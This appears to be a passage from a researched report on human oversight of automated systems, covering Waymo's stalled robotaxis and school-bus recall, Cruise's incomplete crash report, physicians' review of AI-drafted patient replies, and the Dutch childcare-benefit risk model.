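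Emergency staff could see which cars were in the way, but they struggled to tell Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, almost at once, but their messages suggest he did not immediately learn that Waymo had suspended its service.

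Only Waymo and the state had the power to stop the taxis, and Waymo made the decision. Lurie told reporters that he had asked Mawakana to get the cars off the road and that she had agreed. The text messages don't show whether they spoke before or after the suspension. Waymo said in its filing that it suspended service because of slow responses and congestion. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company hadn't stopped sooner because it tries to get passengers to their destinations.

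CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives failed mobile networks as another cause of the delays, because the cars lost contact with their base. In its own account, Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests and does not mention network failures. A loss of signal could have made the delays worse, but the surge would have caused a queue even with perfect reception.

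San Francisco had already seen smaller versions of the problem. Before the state commission approved an expansion of robotaxi services, the city's transport and fire leaders flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune.

### Why one cause can overwhelm the staff

In a hypothetical example, 40 remote workers each clear two requests a minute, or 80 in total. If 60 evenly spaced requests arrive each minute, none has to wait. If 120 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes (1,200 ÷ 80).

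| Requests a minute | Growth of backlog a minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 300 | 3.75 minutes |
| 120 | 40 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |

The queue lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If requests fall back to 60 a minute after half an hour, the workers can reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute, so they need another hour to clear it.

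On an ordinary day, requests would almost never surge to 120 a minute. Suppose 3,000 cars send requests independently, at an average of 60 a minute in total. The standard deviation of the count per minute is about √60, or 7.7, so 120 requests would be nearly eight standard deviations above average. Ordinarily, cars meet separate problems, such as odd cones or a double-parked lorry, at different times. A power cut removes this independence by giving hundreds of cars the same problem at once. A company that staffs for ordinary days will therefore have too few people when a shared cause appears. Michigan's nurses had a similar difficulty in 2020, when one new disease changed the condition of many patients within weeks.

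The example exaggerates how long a queue could get in San Francisco, where only about 800 cars entered the affected area. A car waiting for an answer can't reach another dark traffic light and send another request, so requests slow down as more cars get stuck. This limits the queue but doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind one of the cars.

There are two ways to shorten such a queue. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for catastrophic failures. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra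 check.

### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo's main technical change follows the second approach. Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, cutting requests from 120 to 60 a minute would remove the queue without extra workers.

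The cars may be less safe now that they ask for help less often. Waymo introduced the checks because it thought a person might sometimes prevent a bad crossing. Its account does not include how often this happened, so outsiders can't judge how much the change reduces safety. The change applies only to dark traffic lights, so a flood or an earthquake could still lead hundreds of cars to ask other questions at once.

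Waymo also said that it had trained more staff for its emergency hotline, started sorting problems by urgency and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added or commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings to avoid an area, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Myrna Melgar, one of the city's elected supervisors, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day use but not for disasters.

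A California law passed in 2024 required robotaxi companies, by 1 July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for tighter rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). A faster hotline helps firefighters report a blocked street, but Waymo still has to get the car moving.

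### School buses and a fault that raised no question

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. The local station WXIA-TV broadcast a video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA cited media reports as the prompt and said that other such incidents had probably happened before.

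According to Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's own monitoring found a car passing a school bus on the same date. Waymo only later recognised this as the first known example of the fault.

The fault came from a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The feature and the aim of the release were both reasonable, but together they could cause a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on.

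During a power cut, the software sent questions because it was uncertain. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, the software had reached a definite but wrong conclusion, so nothing triggered a question and people outside the car had to notice the error. In Austin, cameras mounted on school buses recorded the violations, and the school district reported them to the police. A letter from the district listed 19 incidents. In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

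Because driverless taxis are easy to recognise, the district knew which company to write to, and Atlanta's schools could tell bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

### Who decided on the recall

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Counting from the first known event, Waymo took 38 days to decide on the correction and 56 days to finish installing it. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, the last on 14 November.

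The fault first appeared with the 20 August release, but the filing does not mention a rollback to the earlier software. The older version might have brought back other problems, and Waymo would have needed to check it. Meanwhile, cars with the faulty version stayed on the road on school days.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about this request (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), asking whether the company had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times, had developed a suitable software fix, and would file a recall. In early December, NHTSA sent a detailed list of questions, asking Waymo to document similar incidents and explain its response by 20 January 2026.

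On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 cars after reviewing figures that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The cars already had the new software, but the recall put the defect and its remedy on the public record.

Waymo refused to pause its service at school times. In *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, Wilkins quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer. Replacing its taxis with human drivers for a few hours might therefore make the roads more dangerous overall. But a good average is weak evidence about a specific fault that puts children at risk, and a pause limited to school hours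 would have interrupted only part of Waymo's service.

In 2026, Waymo responded more cautiously to another fault, in which cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA says the company restricted freeway driving while it was still developing a remedy. Waymo can therefore withdraw cars from one kind of road without closing the whole service.

### Did the software fix work?

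Violations continued after the update. The Austin district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and its spokesperson said they continued after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If the first of these happened in May, the August release can't have caused it, so Waymo's cars may have had more than one problem with school buses.

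Another problem may be that the remote worker gives the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin. The software asked a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past.

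This time the software stopped the car correctly and sent the right question, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject such advice but did not. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the worker gave that answer. A person who sees the road only through a screen may miss something that the software has partly detected. Five other drivers made the same mistake and passed the bus during the same stop.

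In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

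### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

Regulators can investigate a fault only if they know what happened, and a robotaxi company often holds the most complete recording. Waymo at first refused to tell the state commission how many times its cars had stopped during the power cut, claiming the number was a trade secret. A judge reprimanded the company, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cruise, a rival controlled by General Motors, had done something more serious two years earlier.

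On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging.

Cruise also met officials and tried to show them the video. Lawyers the company later hired found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

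The omission had consequences beyond those of the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Unlike the operators of many other AI systems, Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash, but its first report still left out the movement that regulators most needed to examine.

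## Replies to patients drafted by AI

A patient who opens a message from her doctor usually can't tell whether a language model wrote it. More than 100 health systems use such models to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Patients read test results and write to their clinic through a secure website called a patient portal. When a message arrives, the hospital's software passes it to a language model, which drafts a reply. A doctor or nurse then edits and sends the draft, or ignores it and writes a new reply. Most live trials have used the inbox in Epic's records software, often with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Epic also supplies the sepsis model that Michigan's hospital switched off.

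The patient knows her own symptoms best, but unless the hospital tells her that a model drafted the reply, only the clinician knows there was a draft to check.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies between October 2023 and August 2024. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Low use may mean that clinicians reject bad drafts, but these figures come from audit logs, which can't show whether the drafts they used were correct.

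### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested human review of AI drafts by asking 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to handle 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

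In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians each missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Only five noticed the error in the child's reply. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

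These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error and no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed the wording but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would wrongly count those four drafts as carefully reviewed.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Physicians who think the drafts are safe have little reason to report problems with them.

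### How a draft steers the reader

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says that medicine's clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, comes from a study of mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

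| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with the messages. Most of their drafts were sound, which may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention *functional fixedness*, meaning that a plausible answer makes it harder to think of another diagnosis. Doctors have to ask what could be wrong with the child when they start from the parent's message, but when they start from the draft they may check only its advice on stomach viruses, which may well be sound.

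Better editing tools won't necessarily solve this. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by giving the model instructions. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The drafts were generally accurate, but Sharma and colleagues still saw occasional errors and automation bias.

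### How far the simulation applies to a real clinic

One of the 20 physicians caught all four errors, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25% (95% confidence interval). It is therefore safe to conclude that most such physicians would miss at least one of these errors, but not that 95% would.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so no comparison group answered the same messages unaided. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. The experiment measures how well physicians check drafts, but it can't show whether the drafts made care worse overall.

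The patients were also fictitious. A doctor may check a draft more carefully when she remembers the child and knows that a mistake could kill him, but less carefully when she is answering messages at nine in the evening after a full clinic. The scoping review found that clinicians in live trials needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them, so real users may leave fewer drafts untouched than the simulation suggests. But for each faulty draft in the simulation, at least four physicians made edits without fixing the error.

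The share of faulty drafts, four in 18, is probably higher than in a working clinic. Rarer errors mean fewer bad messages but may also make clinicians review drafts less carefully. The following invented example assumes that clinicians review and send all 10,000 drafts produced each month.

| Drafts | Faulty | Share that clinicians catch | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 2% faulty | 200 | One third | 133 |
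| Newer model, 0.5% faulty | 50 | One third | 33 |
| Newer model, less careful readers | 50 | One tenth | 45 |

In this example, a better model helps patients even if clinicians become much worse at checking its replies. In the last row, however, human review stops only five faulty replies a month.

Studies from 2026 used newer models or real messages, but they measured the quality of drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written each reply. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts scored 2.95, while hospital-managed systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians thought drafts from the hospital-managed systems would need less editing than Epic's. They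 still had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations, and Cao and colleagues conclude that a person must review replies before they are sent.

A Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with what physicians would write, using 146,000 real portal conversations with more than 10,000 patients. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A missing question may be harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Two of the four errors in the simulation were similar omissions, in which the drafts overlooked signs of an emergency.

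*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two effects of a poor draft. Correcting the faults a clinician notices adds to her work, and any she misses reach the patient. The 2026 studies mostly concern the extra work. Nobody appears to have repeated the test by Biro and colleagues with a 2026 model, or measured how many faulty drafts clinicians send to real patients.

Software could provide a second check on the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), from Stanford, sets out 59 kinds of error and tests a program that looks for them by comparing each draft with replies to similar past messages. The program ran on more than 1,500 messages, but it agreed with human reviewers on only half of the 100 they checked. That was better than a version that didn't use past messages, but still far from good enough to replace the clinician.

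### What patients think when a hospital tells them

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tests how disclosure affects patients' satisfaction. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed members of the patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 of the 2,511 invited took part.

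Each person read up to three invented exchanges: one about a routine refill, one about a drug's side effect, and one about a scan that might show cancer. The researchers varied whether a doctor or GPT-3.5 had written the reply and, separately, whether a note attributed it to a person, to AI, or to nobody. Because some notes were false, the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

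On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than with doctors' replies, perhaps because the AI replies were longer and more detailed. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when a note attributed the reply to AI than when it named a person, and 0.09 points lower than when there was no note. The share of people satisfied with the reply was 78% with the AI note, 82% with the human one and 81% with none.

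The label's effect did not detectably depend on whether AI or a doctor wrote the reply, so the two effects can be added. With honest labels, an AI reply would then score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's (0.30 − 0.13). Concern about satisfaction is therefore a weak reason for a hospital not to disclose AI authorship. Cavalier and colleagues agree, and recommend disclosure because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from.

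In a follow-up survey, a third of respondents chose "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" as their favourite wording, and Duke planned to use it. The sentence is short and reassuring, but it would mislead a patient whose doctor had sent the draft unchanged, because the tool would have written the message and the doctor would only have approved it.

Respondents were older and more educated than non-respondents, and they judged imaginary messages about somebody else's health. More importantly, physicians had checked every AI reply for accuracy. Cavalier and colleagues go too far in writing that their results suggest patients do not experience automation bias. That bias appears when people accept wrong advice, and the survey contained none by design.

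### Does a label help people catch errors?

Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that lay readers rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The readers guessed the source correctly only about half the time. They trusted an accurate AI answer more when the researchers attributed it to a doctor.

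An "AI-generated" label is useful as a safety measure only if it lowers trust in wrong replies more than in right ones. There is no obvious reason why it should, since, as *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out, the label indicates where a text came from, not whether it is true.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether patients catch more errors in a clinic's reply when they know AI drafted it. The closest experiments studied other readers or other kinds of warning.

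Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the grade was always wrong. The researchers asked each teacher for her own grade. A checklist marked every answer as correct or incorrect, which made the right grade easy to work out.

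Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less well when the grades were labeled as AI-generated than when they came from a colleague. With a colleague's grade, the teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the right one, and with the AI label that gap was 22% larger. When the grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in the AI. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The result also may not apply to replies to patients, who have more reason to question bad advice that could hurt them than a teacher has to question a harsh grade.

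*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. A note on each piece indicated whether its author had used AI. The note changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they wrote. The paper doesn't report how many bugs the engineers caught, which is the figure needed here. Nearly all the engineers themselves used AI to write code, and some may not have noticed the note.

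A direct warning may work better than a label. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. Both groups knew they were using AI, so the difference came from the warning. However, these figures are self-reported, and the two groups gave statistically similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong.

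### How well patients might check

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of health advice that they knew came from a chatbot. For the five wrong answers, an average of 58% of people disagreed that the advice was accurate. This share was highest for heartburn and lowest, at 42%, for chest pain and for headaches that affected sight. Disclaimers on some answers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

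The participants also doubted good advice. On average, 14% of them disagreed with each of the ten accurate answers. Suppose patients were equally suspicious of the 10,000 replies in the first row of the earlier example, 133 of which were still faulty after review. They would doubt about 77 of the faulty replies and 1,340 of the sound ones. Only about one in 18 of their doubts would be justified, a lower positive predictive value than the sepsis alerts had at Michigan.

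Real patients might be better or worse at spotting inaccuracy. Denecke and Gabarron asked people to look for it, which most patients don't do when they read a message from their doctor. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, and the study was not a randomised test. Patients who have doubts may say nothing. Still, the example shows that a clinic inviting patients to question its replies should expect many false alarms and will need someone to sort them.

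### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer saying so and clear instructions for contacting a person. The rule doesn't cover messages about appointments or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

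Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message (law quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). An August 2024 summary by the Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule, lists this exemption among recent amendments to the bill.

The 20 physicians in the simulation did what the exemption describes. If they had been answering real patients in California, they could have legally sent the parent of the child with ketoacidosis advice about a stomach virus without a disclaimer, as long as they had read the draft. A physician who only skimmed it would not have met the exemption's condition, but neither the parent nor the board could have told that from the message.

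There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. It encourages clinics to have a professional read every reply, because they can then leave out the disclaimer. A reader who catches only a third of errors is better than none. The exemption also makes the remaining labels more informative, because a patient who sees one learns that a clinician may not have checked the advice. If every message carried a label, patients might soon ignore it, as nurses ignore an alert that sounds all day. A doctor who has rewritten most of a draft can also fairly claim to be its author.

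Another argument against labelling replies as AI-drafted is that a label might tempt doctors to blame the model for errors. A doctor who signs a reply is responsible for it, whether she started from a model's draft, a colleague's notes or a template.

These arguments are strongest where review is thorough, but the law doesn't measure how thorough it is. In the earlier example, a clinic would send 133 faulty replies if it reviewed every draft and labelled none, and 200 if it labelled every draft and reviewed none. Patients would have to notice 67 of those 200 for labelling alone to work as well as review alone. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey doubted a larger share of wrong answers than that, but doubting advice is easier than finding out what to do instead. Review and labelling also work together, and the exemption lets a clinic stop labelling drafts once it reviews them.

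A narrower exemption could waive the disclaimer for reviewed messages but keep the instructions for reaching a person. Hospitals could also test their reviewers by planting faulty drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and blocking those drafts from reaching patients. The share that clinicians caught would at least show how effective the review was.

### What a patient could do with the information

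The four errors in the simulation differ in how easily a patient could find them.

| Error | What the patient or parent could check |
|---|---|
| Misspelled drug name | The label on the medicine |
| Outdated vaccine advice | Current public guidance |
| Missed signs of a blood clot | Very little, unless she already knows the signs |
| Ketoacidosis taken for a stomach virus | Whether the child is getting worse |

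The two errors that look minor are the easiest for a patient to check, but checking the replies in the two emergencies takes knowledge that she wrote to her doctor to get. A label might still help in an emergency if it made a worried parent call sooner. It would also let the parent name the drafting tool when reporting the fault.

However, disclosure may shift the work of checking a reply from a trained clinician to someone who is ill. A patient who distrusts a correct reply might delay treatment, and one who writes back to check it adds to the volume of messages that led hospitals to adopt the drafts. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients and that a full technical explanation may overwhelm them.

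The patients' rights argument for disclosure doesn't depend on how many errors patients find. Cavalier and colleagues note that doctors already hold more power than patients, and that hiding how a reply was written makes this worse. On the present evidence, this argument is stronger than the one from safety. Disclosure lowers measured satisfaction only slightly, but nobody has yet measured how many errors it helps catch. A patient who gets an unlabelled reply can at least write back, unlike someone an office has scored with a system it never mentioned.

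A patient's complaint about an AI-drafted reply arrives in the same inbox as her first message. The clinician who reads it can correct the advice, but the people who maintain the tool won't learn of the fault unless the clinician reports it to them. In a system like the one in New York, where the software drafted an answer to every message, it would also draft the first answer to the complaint.

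## Dutch welfare checks and the people who were not told

Between April 2013 and November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. The authority did not tell the parents, who knew only that a payment was late or that an official wanted more documents.

The benefit repays part of the cost of registered childcare to about 583,000 households. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and later works out how much each family was entitled to. The office built the model itself, so it was both provider and deployer, and its caseworkers were the operators. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was one of several causes, and probably not the largest.

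### A score learned from old files

The benefits office trained the model on thousands of applications that caseworkers had checked and found correct or incorrect. The model gave more weight to features that better separated the two groups. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary responsible for benefits, gives the distance between home and childcare as an example. If errors were more common beyond 10 kilometres, the model raised the score of every family living farther away than that. It also used income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. How much parents themselves paid towards the childcare bill was often a strong indicator, because caseworkers had found more errors among those who paid little.

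Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office added it partly because of a recent fraud in which criminals had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble applying. The model treated someone with Dutch and Turkish nationality the same as someone with only Dutch nationality.

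Each month the model gave new applications and changes to existing ones a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that caseworkers checked 100 a month. The ministry said the number depended on how many staff were available.

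The report reproduces part of the May 2018 scorecard, which gave 8 points for one value of the nationality indicator and −1 for the other. The director of the benefits office said that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to people without it. She added that this alone could never produce a high score, which may be true. But the office picked files from the top of a ranking, so if two parents differed only in nationality and the cut-off fell between their scores, nationality alone determined which one the office checked.

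Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. One advantage of this was that they couldn't simply defer to the score. But a Dutch caseworker who noticed that many of her files came from foreign families couldn't tell whether this was because of the model, a colleague or chance. Michigan's nurses, by contrast, knew which alerts came from the sepsis model.

The office kept retraining the model on newly checked files, including those the model had selected. The office also added some files chosen at random, so the model could learn about families it had not selected. But the labels could be wrong. The ministry admitted that the office sometimes failed to record documents properly and then wrongly cut a family's benefit. If staff entered such a file as an incorrect application, the model learned from the office's mistake as though the parent had made it.

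Retraining in October 2018 removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. The ministry thinks this may be partly because applicants were getting better help, some of it in other languages. Nationality still had a little predictive value in the separate model for rent benefit, so the office kept it there until April 2019. Retraining tests whether an indicator helps to predict errors, not whether using it is lawful. The data protection authority later found that using nationality in the childcare model was unlawful and discriminatory, partly because the office could have used less intrusive information.

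### What the model did and what the rules did

The model ran for about 79 months. At 100 files a month, it would have selected about 7,900 childcare applications, some of them from the same families. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021, though not all had proved their case. The number of files the office checked each month varied, but unless it was usually several times more than 100, most of these parents' troubles must have started in some way other than selection by the model.

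Officials also found people to investigate through their own searches. A team set up in 2013 to combat organised fraud investigated childcare agencies and the families who used them, and its members looked up applicants' nationalities. In one case, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials, without using a model, to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Small errors then led to large debts, because the office could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parents' own share. The state repaid up to 96% of childcare costs for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. If a family spent €15,000 a year on childcare and could not show that it had paid its full share, it could owe as much as €14,400 if its income was low, or €5,000 if its income was high.

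| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Parents' own share | €600 | €10,000 |
| Amount the office could reclaim | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The poorer family could owe nearly three times as much over a payment of €600. If a caseworker had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, the tax authority automatically attributed any debt above €3,000 to intent or gross negligence, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary inquiry, says officials used this threshold only to get through thousands of requests faster. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud checks, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

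A more accurate model would have made some of this worse, since it would have found more missing signatures. The model itself delayed payments and distributed checks unequally. Amnesty International describes the delay as a suspension of benefits. In the ministry's narrower account, new applicants waited one to several months, while families already receiving the benefit kept their old payments and waited only for an increase. Either wait could put a family in difficulty if the childcare bill was due.

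The selection disproportionately affected the people least able to cope with a debt. The ministry found that single parents, city residents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. It attributes part of this to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but does not rule out bias in the model.

### What a parent could appeal

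A parent could object to the office's decision about her benefit, but not to the score, because she had never heard of it.

| Question | Could she raise it without knowing of the model? |
|---|---|
| Did my child attend for the hours I claimed? | Yes, with the childcare centre's records |
| Did I pay my own share? | Yes, with bank statements |
| Which document is missing? | She could ask, but the office often did not answer |
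| Why did the office check my file? | She could ask, but had no reason to suspect a model |
| Did my nationality raise my score? | No |
| Does the office check families like mine more often? | Not from her own file |

Amnesty International found that parents could not bring claims about discrimination in the model because they did not know how it had treated them. In Amnesty's interpretation, even the European right to an explanation of automated decisions did not apply to them, because a caseworker had taken part in the decision.

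Knowing about the model would not have been enough to win an appeal, either. In an invented example, an office checks 200 of 1,000 families of foreign descent and 100 of 1,000 other families. One in ten families in each group has made an error, so the office reclaims money from 20 families of foreign descent and 10 others. All 30 did make an error, so an appeal about the facts would fail. The office's success rate also looks fair, because 10% of its checks find an error in both groups. To see the difference, someone would have to count how many families the office checked in each group.

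The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later made such a count, using all applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks or other supervision. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, whom the model scored as Dutch, so the nationality indicator can't explain the whole gap. Other indicators, such as income, and officials' own searches may also have disadvantaged them.

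Appeals can still help to find faults if someone studies them together. Because the benefits office also reviewed files chosen at random, it could have compared how often parents won appeals in those cases and in the ones the model selected. A higher rate among the model's selections would have been a reason to investigate. The ministry's letter describes reviews of the model's technical workings, how staff handled its files and how much money it brought in, but no comparison of this kind. In the letter, the ministry admits that the office gave too little thought to the output as a whole until late 2019.

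### How the model came to light

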